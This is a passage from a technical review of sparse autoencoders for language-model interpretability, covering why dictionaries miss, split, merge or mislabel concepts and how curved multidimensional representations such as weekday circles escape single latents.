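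Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the smaller-data and larger-data dictionaries converge as the data grow, but only under strong conditions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose got different dictionaries from the same data by changing the seed, which gives reason to doubt that SAEs meet these conditions in practice.

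The early levelling-off is weak evidence about rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear 0.5 times on average in the reference run's 500 million tokens, so most such concepts would be missing from the reference too. Comparing a small run with the reference can't detect a gap that both share. Standard test concepts also tend to have plenty of labelled examples. For a rare concept, the relevant quantity is how many times it appears in the SAE's training data, and a million well-chosen tokens can contain more examples than a billion random ones.

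### What retraining can settle

If an SAE has no latent for a concept, a researcher can train another SAE on the same model and layer, with more latents or more suitable text. If the new SAE has a latent that tracks the concept, the first gap was a discovery failure, because the model did not change between the two runs and must already have contained the information. This holds even if the new latent appeared only because of a lucky random seed.

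The researcher still has to show that the match is real. The latent should identify the concept on examples that weren't used to choose it, and do so better than the best latent in an untrained dictionary of the same size. Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. Kissane and colleagues answered it for refusal by removing the latent's direction, which changed the model's behavior.

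If the new SAE also has no latent for the concept, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the SAE was to learn one if the model represents the concept. A researcher might start with even odds that it does. If a represented concept of that frequency has a 95% chance of getting a latent, finding none raises the probability that the model lacks the concept from 50% to about 95%. If the chance is 50%, as it roughly is at the threshold, the probability rises only to 67%. For a concept so rare that the chance is 5%, retraining provides almost no evidence, since the probability rises only to 51%.

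These chances are hard to know for a particular concept, but the researcher can estimate them by checking how many comparable concepts have latents. The comparable concepts should appear about as often in the SAE's training text, and there should be separate evidence that the model represents them. Even if most of them have latents, the model might still represent the missing concept at another layer or in a form that no single latent can capture. In either case, a wider dictionary or better training text might not produce a latent for it.

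## How training for sparsity splits, merges or disables latents

A dictionary can also fail on very common concepts. Many English words begin with S, and a linear probe on a language model's activations can identify them. But an SAE trained on the same activations can have a latent for "starts with S" that is inactive on "short". More training text would not remove this exception, because the exception lowers the SAE's loss.

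### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this case in Gemma 2 2B. First letters make a convenient test because there is always a right answer. Each prompt gave a few solved examples and then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The researchers recorded the model's activation on the new word, here "dog", and trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations. For each probe, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

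In one SAE at layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and 1 is perfect.) In a sample prompt, this latent was active on every S-word except "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

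The loss function shows why training produces such exceptions. Suppose that the activation for most S-words contains a direction $\mathbf{s}$, for "starts with S", and that the activation for "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for everything specific to that word. Let both directions have length 1 and be perpendicular. A clean dictionary would have one latent for $\mathbf{s}$ and one for $\mathbf{w}$. Both would be active on "short", with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. Now compare this dictionary:

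| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on other S-words | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" | $\mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ | 0 | 1 |

It still reconstructs every word just as exactly, but "short" now needs one active latent instead of two. The penalty on that word falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, which is $\lambda$ times the length of $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can use the freed place among its $k$ active latents for something else. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The specific latent now also represents the general concept, so the general latent stays inactive on "short".

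The saving depends on a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. If $\mathbf{w}$ sometimes occurred alone, the "short" latent would still add $\mathbf{s}$ to the reconstruction, which would increase the error. A simulation with four features fits this account. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of them occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the latent for the rarer one, and the other two latents were unaffected.

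Gemma's "short" latent behaves as the account predicts. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent typically is on its own words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it on "short" affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. Zeroing it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it, so the "short" latent held the information about the letter.

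To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues use three steps:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They fit a classifier to the best single latent, then to the best two, and so on, and keep an additional latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much every other latent contributes to the model's choice of the right letter. The word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

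The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It was above zero in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate rose as dictionaries got wider and as L0 fell. Widening a dictionary can therefore add latents for rare concepts while making the latents for common concepts miss more instances.

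The researchers consider their rates an underestimate because the method doesn't count cases in which several latents absorb the concept together or the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already copied the letter to a later token. But spelling may be unusually favourable to absorption, since every latent for a particular word falls under exactly one first letter. The rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different. If absorption occurs there, a "deception" latent would miss the kinds of deception for which the SAE has a more specific latent.

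### Splitting

Splitting replaces a general latent with several narrower ones, whereas absorption leaves the general latent in place but stops it from firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues describe a layer 0 SAE with one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both does much better than one that uses either alone. They don't regard splitting as a serious problem, because the two latents are easy to find and a researcher may want the two cases kept separate. But anyone who tests latents one at a time would conclude that the SAE has only a mediocre latent for the letter.

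Other splits follow no boundary that a person would draw. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting SAE latents and their automatic explanations, which three interpretability researchers used on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. One of them found a latent that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". The first appeared to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". Each latent had an accurate explanation, so the researcher could see the flaw only by comparing the two.

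Kim and colleagues report few of these arbitrary splits, between 18 and 57 latents depending on the researcher. However, by default their tool compares only latents whose decoder directions have a similarity of at least 0.40, so it could miss an absorbing latent that carries only a small component of the general concept.

### Merging in a narrow dictionary

If the dictionary has too few latents, training can merge concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show this with a single latent and two features. The features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the second occurs only together with the first. On 30% of inputs the first feature is active alone, and on 10% both are active. If the latent's direction leans away from the first feature and towards the second by an angle $\theta$, and the encoder uses the same direction as the decoder, the average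 reconstruction error is

$$0.3 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that represents only the first feature has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is tilted about 17 degrees toward the second feature, so that it contains about 0.3 of the second feature for each unit of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because adding the second feature never makes the latent active on more inputs.

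Chanin and colleagues call the effect hedging. It can occur when a feature that has a latent is correlated with one that doesn't, even without a hierarchy. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative component of the missing feature. If they tend to occur together but don't form a strict hierarchy, a strong enough sparsity penalty can keep the missing feature out of the latent.

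Changing the dictionary's width can't fix both hedging and absorption, because hedging comes from the reconstruction term and gets worse as the dictionary narrows, while absorption comes from sparsity and gets worse as it widens. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the smallest must reconstruct the activation on its own, reduce absorption. But the smallest dictionary is very narrow, so it hedges more. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several tests by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. They don't expect one set of loss weights to remove both problems for every latent.

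To detect hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent contained part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. They measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

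In one SAE with 8,192 latents, a newly added latent responded to the loading of style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most from this addition responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for such links. So the SAE had already captured part of the missing concept in its "rel" latent. A classifier that uses all the latents can therefore get some information about a concept even when the dictionary lacks a latent for it.

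### Merging at the wrong L0

A wide dictionary can also merge concepts if its L0, the number of active latents per token, is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in other features, but the SAE reconstructed its inputs better than a dictionary with the correct directions and the same L0 (mean squared error of 2.73 versus 4.88). In a smaller simulation, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary with a slightly low L0 moved away from it during training.

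This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0. Below the correct L0, a perfect dictionary would lose that comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also expect some mixtures to include negative amounts of unrelated concepts. For example, a low-L0 latent for French poetry would contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because a text about French poetry is unlikely to mention him.

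Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others stayed correct. SAEs that started with a high L0 and were lowered to 11 learned the right features, while those that started low and were raised to 11 did not fully recover. Raising L0 late in training may not repair a dictionary that began too sparse.

In a real model nobody knows the correct L0, so the researchers propose an indirect sign of it. Mixed latents share components and so tend to overlap. The average overlap between pairs of decoder directions is

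$$c = \frac{1}{\binom{F}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \right| ,$$

and in the simulations it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, their method picked an L0 at which a few latents also predicted known concepts best. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If they are right, many of the poor latents in public dictionaries result from a setting that researchers could change. But the simulations assume features with perpendicular directions, and the evidence from Gemma comes from one model.

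### Latents that miss paraphrases

Researchers usually judge a latent by the texts that activate it, which can't reveal the texts it misses. To test for misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect 15 texts that activate a latent and ask a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it. They don't give the writing model a description of the latent, so a bad description cannot cause a low score.

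They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts caused the low sensitivity scores, human judges compared 62 that had failed to activate their latent with texts that had activated it. The judges rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

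About 6% of well-understood latents therefore miss at least half of the cases they seem to cover. This figure covers the easier latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded any that were too rare to yield 15 examples or that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters removed 79% of the latents at this width. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, across seven designs. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the test doesn't identify why a latent misses a particular case.

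In TopK SAEs, a latent can also drop out because others overtake it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a study from September 2026, compared GPT-2's activations on texts and their paraphrases. They varied the width of the dictionary and the number $k$ of latents that the SAE keeps. Width made little difference to whether rare latents stayed active on the paraphrase, but $k$ made a large one. (They call a latent rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which is still frequent next to a concept that occurs once in a million tokens.)

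| $k$ | Sensitivity of rare latents | Examples with a near tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

As $k$ grows, the latents on either side of the cut-off have increasingly similar values, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case with $k = 128$, a rare latent was the lowest-ranked active latent, 0.022 above the next value. On a paraphrase, it fell to rank 155, and the SAE set it to zero. Active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so the usual quality score did not reflect this problem.

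These results may not contradict the advice to raise L0, because the two papers examine different properties. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ask whether latents have the right directions, while Huang and colleagues ask whether a latent stays active when the wording changes. A higher $k$ could improve the directions and still put more latents near the cut-off. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's token activations into a single vector before measuring sensitivity, although the SAE was trained on single tokens. An average over a whole sentence is likely to contain more concepts than one token, so their rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Some of the latents that became inactive may also respond to wording that the paraphrase changed.

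Huang and colleagues tried a repair that trains the SAE to keep a text's active latents above the closest competing latents when the text is paraphrased. On GPT-2, it raised the sensitivity of rare latents on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma 2 9B. A researcher who only wants to know whether a concept is present can skip this training and look at the latents' values before the SAE applies the cut-off. A latent at rank 155 of 12,288 still carries evidence of the concept.

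### Dead latents and dominant directions

Some latents never fire at all. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but over 70% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to dimensions of the activation whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation, a latent's value before the ReLU is

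$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + b_i .$$

The term $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the same for every token. When $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is large, this constant outweighs the part that depends on the text. Latents that start out pointing away from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are always below zero, and in a TopK SAE, latents that point towards $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ fill the top $k$ places on every token.

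Simon and colleagues measure the problem as $\gamma = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert / \lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ is the variation in each dimension. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that the TopK rule left dead at the start of training. Dead latents can revive if the SAE learns to offset the average activation, but this takes far too long when $\gamma$ is high. Subtracting the average before training eliminated these deaths in every model they tested.

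Outliers probably don't explain all dead latents. In the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose steeply with width. All three used the same layer, and $\gamma$ is a property of the layer, so something else must account for the rise.

Extreme values can also distort a dictionary whose latents are alive. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) reports that in the middle layers of ten models, these values put 70–99.9% of the variance along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

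Explained variance then says little about anything else. Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1 - w_1} .$$

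For Qwen, the reported score understated the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about 890. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE also used about 63 of its 64 active latents on that direction, leaving about one for other concepts.

A TopK SAE can rebuild one strong direction from many different sets of latents, and each training run finds its own set, so which latents look important depends partly on the run. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Someone who inspected only the most influential latents would mostly see latents specific to one random seed.

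The remedy is to remove the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to its output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. Some public SAEs avoid most of the problem by rescaling activations or discarding the extreme tokens. For example, the first Gemma Scope collection has nearly the same error with and without the dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2, however, the error outside that direction is typically about twice the reported error.

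### Labels that hide a good latent

A researcher who searches the dictionary by label can miss a reliable latent if its label is wrong. A second language model usually grades the labels, but a low grade can mean that either the latent or the label is bad. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE to distinguish these two cases. For each latent, DECODE shows 20 texts that activate it, explanations from three language models, and three scores for each explanation. The researcher first looks for a pattern in the texts and then checks whether the explanations mention it.

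All three researchers in the study attributed most failures to the SAE. In their final classifications, 45–51% of the latents had a good explanation and 43–46% had no coherent pattern to explain. Nearly all of the remaining 5–9% had a pattern that the explanations missed, such as a shared word fragment or topic.

These percentages are rough because each researcher judged only about 90 to 110 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Measured against a more careful set of 233 labels, the automatic labels had F1 scores of only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the manual ones. In the careful set, the explanations had missed a pattern for 27 of the 233 latents, though the tool was designed to select difficult cases. Bad labels therefore hide a minority of usable latents, but in a dictionary of this size that could still be many hundreds.

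Some patterns are also hard for people to see. A researcher at first rejected the explanation "missing" for one latent because few of the texts seemed to match, but later saw the pattern in phrases like "citation omitted". Other explanations are too broad. Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding an automatic explanation to their prompts made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent.

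### Different seeds, different dictionaries

These problems also depend partly on the random seed. The two Llama 3 8B dictionaries of 131,000 latents, for example, shared only about 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42%.

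Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some were quite clear. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in another run was a vague latent for characters inside longer words, so a search of that second run would not have found the legal concept.

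Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much higher consistency is attainable and that researchers should report it routinely. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries so as to make the average similarity as high as possible:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{F} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left| \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}) \right| ,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ are decoder directions from the two runs and $\pi$ pairs them one to one. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80. Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its latents. They argue that TopK training pushes towards these conditions. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, however, and SAEs on language models always leave some error.

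Two runs can have an average similarity of 0.80 while sharing fewer than 80% of their latents. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but Paulo and Belrose's threshold would count only 60% as shared. Song and colleagues also used a smaller model and dictionary than the Llama comparison, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows that careful choices help, but not that large SAEs on large models can be equally stable. Unlike Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, perhaps because the two groups studied different parts of the model and tuned their SAEs differently.

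Latents that fire often are also much more consistent between training runs. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. An overall score of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that a latent for a rare concept would reappear in another run.

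The most detailed evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Concepts that occupy several dimensions may be one reason each run divides some regions of the activation space differently.

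Gerasimov and colleagues found that the recurring latents matter most for reconstruction and prediction. They compared large random groups of stable and unstable latents, whereas Delisle and Tan's apparently conflicting finding concerns the top 50. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for more important latents to recur more often.

### Searching several dictionaries

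Because SAEs trained with different seeds learn somewhat different latents, a researcher who has failed to find a concept can train several and search them all. As with any retraining, one good latent is enough to show a discovery failure. Checking that latent on fresh examples matters even more here, because searching nine dictionaries gives nine times as many chances of a lucky match.

If none of the nine runs has a suitable latent, treating each failure as separate evidence can overstate the probability that the model lacks the concept. Suppose that the model has a 50% chance of representing the concept, and that a represented concept of this kind gets a latent in 47.5% of runs on average. If the runs were independent, the probability that all nine would miss a represented concept would be $0.525^9$, or 0.3%. The probability that the model lacks the concept would then rise from 50% to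 99.7%.

But the average could hide two groups of concepts, as it does in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Suppose that half of the represented concepts get a latent in 95% of runs and the other half never do, because they are too rare or because other latents always absorb them. The first run that fails to produce a latent for a concept then raises the probability that the model lacks it from 50% to 66%. Eight more failures raise it only to 67%, because the first already makes it unlikely that the concept is one that usually gets a latent.

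Published recurrence rates can't show how large the second group is, because they cover only latents that appeared in at least one run. They leave out any concept that never gets a latent. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting how many runs have a reliable latent for each first letter in the absorption study by Chanin and colleagues, where probes had already shown that the model represents these letters.

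If SAEs trained with different seeds all lack a concept, that mainly rules out an unlucky seed as the cause. The cause could still be something the runs share, such as the training text, the width or the L0. A researcher who can afford nine SAEs would therefore usually learn more by varying these settings along with the seed. For example, narrow SAEs are less prone to absorption, and wide SAEs are less prone to hedging. Public collections may offer less variety than they seem to. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed.

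## Representations that no single latent can express

Language models represent some concepts with two or more numbers at once. A single latent can't express such a concept because it supplies only one number. The model has the concept, and the SAE may reconstruct it well, but no single latent corresponds to it, and retraining the SAE with a different seed, width or set of texts can't produce one.

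### The circle of weekdays

The standard example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day $d$ has the position

$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right),$$

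so it takes two coordinates to say which day it is.

Any two features can be plotted together in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for when a plane holds a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. If the latitude and longitude of a place were independent, for example, they would be two features, and if breeds of dog never occurred together, each breed would be a separate feature. A circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated, since knowing one narrows the other to at most two values. Real activations satisfy the criterion only to varying degrees. The weekday group ranked ninth for irreducibility among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents.

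The researchers found these circles with SAEs by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and plotting what each group jointly added to the reconstruction. The dictionary therefore contained the circles, but only as groups of latents.

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the point on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, so the circle's two coordinates held nearly all the information about the day that mattered for the answer.

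Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle was the basic unit of computation in these tasks, but later work supports the narrower conclusion that it shows how the model stores a month. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also represents months as a circle but doesn't add by rotating along it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers took the part of the activation that holds the sum in the prompt "6+8=" and copied it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

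### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose the seven days of the week are represented as points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. A latent points in one direction from the center, and its value for a day is how far that day lies along the direction, or zero if the day lies the opposite way. A latent that points at Wednesday has a value of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and zero for the other four days. No latent can have a positive value for all seven days, because the values would add up to zero if negative ones weren't cut off. A constant offset could make them all positive, but the latent would then also be active on text that mentions no day of the week.

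Four latents, pointing to 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, are enough to reconstruct every point on a circle. But a point midway between two of them needs both, each with a value of about 0.71, for a sparsity penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Adding a latent that points straight at it reduces the penalty to $\lambda$. Training therefore favours more latents, each covering a shorter arc. For days of the week, the dictionary ends up with a "Wednesday" latent, a "Thursday" latent and so on, but none for the variable that links them. Researchers call this tiling. Michaud and colleagues observed it in ReLU SAEs trained on a plain circle, where the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24.

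The real shape in GPT-2 is closer to a cone, because the activations for days of the week also vary in intensity. An SAE could learn a latent for the cone's axis that fires on every day of the week, but no single latent can express which day it is.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how quickly the number of tiles grows. Suppose that a feature of size $t$ fills part of a $d$-dimensional space, and that the SAE may use at most $k$ latents for it on any one input. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, then keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires at least

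$$C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. For a four-dimensional feature the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the minimum by eight. A wider dictionary of the same kind therefore gives finer tiles rather than a latent for the whole feature. If $k$ is at least $d$, a small fixed set of directions is enough to reconstruct the feature. But Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a penalty on total activity still rewards extra directions, as in the clock example. That second proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

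They also found 77 latents in an ordinary SAE for Mistral 7B that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activity of the 77. Their own design replaces single latents with small groups of directions that switch on and off together. Two of these groups accounted for 67% of the corresponding activity, and one of the two contained a complete ring of months in calendar order.

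### What each SAE design assumes

Hindupur and colleagues make a more general argument, which covers concepts of any shape. An SAE's encoder first computes a number $v_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$ for each latent. It then replaces the vector $\mathbf{v}$ of these numbers with the closest vector in a permitted set $S$:

$$\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x}) = \underset{\mathbf{u} \in S}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 .$$

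This operation is called a projection onto $S$, and SAE designs differ in their choice of $S$. In a ReLU SAE, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. In a TopK SAE, the vectors in $S$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. For $\mathbf{v} = (0.9, 0.5, -0.3)$, a ReLU SAE gives $(0.9, 0.5, 0)$ and a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ gives $(0.9, 0, 0)$. A JumpReLU SAE combines the ReLU with a step function, which is itself a projection.

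The permitted set limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, which is why these regions have flat boundaries in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only where its value is among the $k$ largest, so its region is a wedge whose edges depend on the other latents. Wedges suit concepts that differ in angle. Because $k$ is the same for every input, a TopK SAE also works best if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence between an SAE's design and the data it suits a duality, because knowledge of the data would also suggest a design.

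To test this, they trained several designs on the same two-dimensional data, in which each concept was a cluster of points. A flat boundary could separate the clusters far from the origin from the rest, but not the clusters close to it. The best latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a perfect F1 score for a distant cluster but never more than about 0.5 for a close one. TopK latents had middling scores on both. The researchers also built a design called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. Trained on the same data, it had a perfect latent for both clusters.

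A second experiment used clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for the larger clusters.

These experiments show that an SAE's design affects what it can find, but they favoured SpaDE because each data point belonged to a single concept, whereas a language model's activation usually combines several. SpaDE rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of stored points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works badly for combinations, because each stored point has to represent a whole combination, such as a particular day with a particular colour, so the dictionary cannot separate the two concepts. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 85% for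 the SAEs in the paper's main experiments.

### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues mainly asked how ordinary SAEs represent concepts that vary continuously. Such a concept traces a curved, low-dimensional shape in activation space, which they call a manifold. They studied nine manifolds at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, including those for weekdays, years, colours, temperatures, ages and political bias, and trained SAEs of five designs at that layer. For several of the manifolds, moving an activation along the manifold changed the model's output smoothly, for example from one weekday to the next, so these manifolds affect what the model does.

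The researchers say an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, with no more latents than the manifold has dimensions. To test for this, they built a group for each concept by repeatedly adding the latent that explained the most remaining variance. The share of variance explained levelled off only when the group was much larger than the concept's dimension. None of the five SAE designs captured the manifolds compactly. Many latents also covered overlapping parts of a manifold, which the researchers call dilution.

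For example, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others fired on years in the same decade. No single latent represented an individual year, but the two kinds together indicated it, much as two digits do.

If the latents for a concept are scattered through a dictionary, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and fitted the model

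$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents. A positive link means they tend to fire together, and a negative link means they tend to exclude each other, as tiles for different days would. In a very small test, on nine latents from three known concepts, these links separated the concepts clearly, while directional similarity did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

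They conclude that dictionaries that change with the random seed, latents that are unreliable for steering a model, and latents that resist automatic labelling may all arise because researchers interpret single directions when the model's concepts are curved. On this view, many negative findings about SAEs reflect this mismatch of geometry rather than a failure of the SAEs.

### How common manifolds could crowd out rare features

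Tiling could also cause misses elsewhere in the dictionary. In the simple capacity model that explains why SAEs favour frequent features, each feature needs one latent. Michaud and colleagues extend it by letting feature $i$ have $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that additional tiles keep lowering the loss slowly for a long time. With feature frequencies $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the best division of $N$ latents is

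$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} .$$

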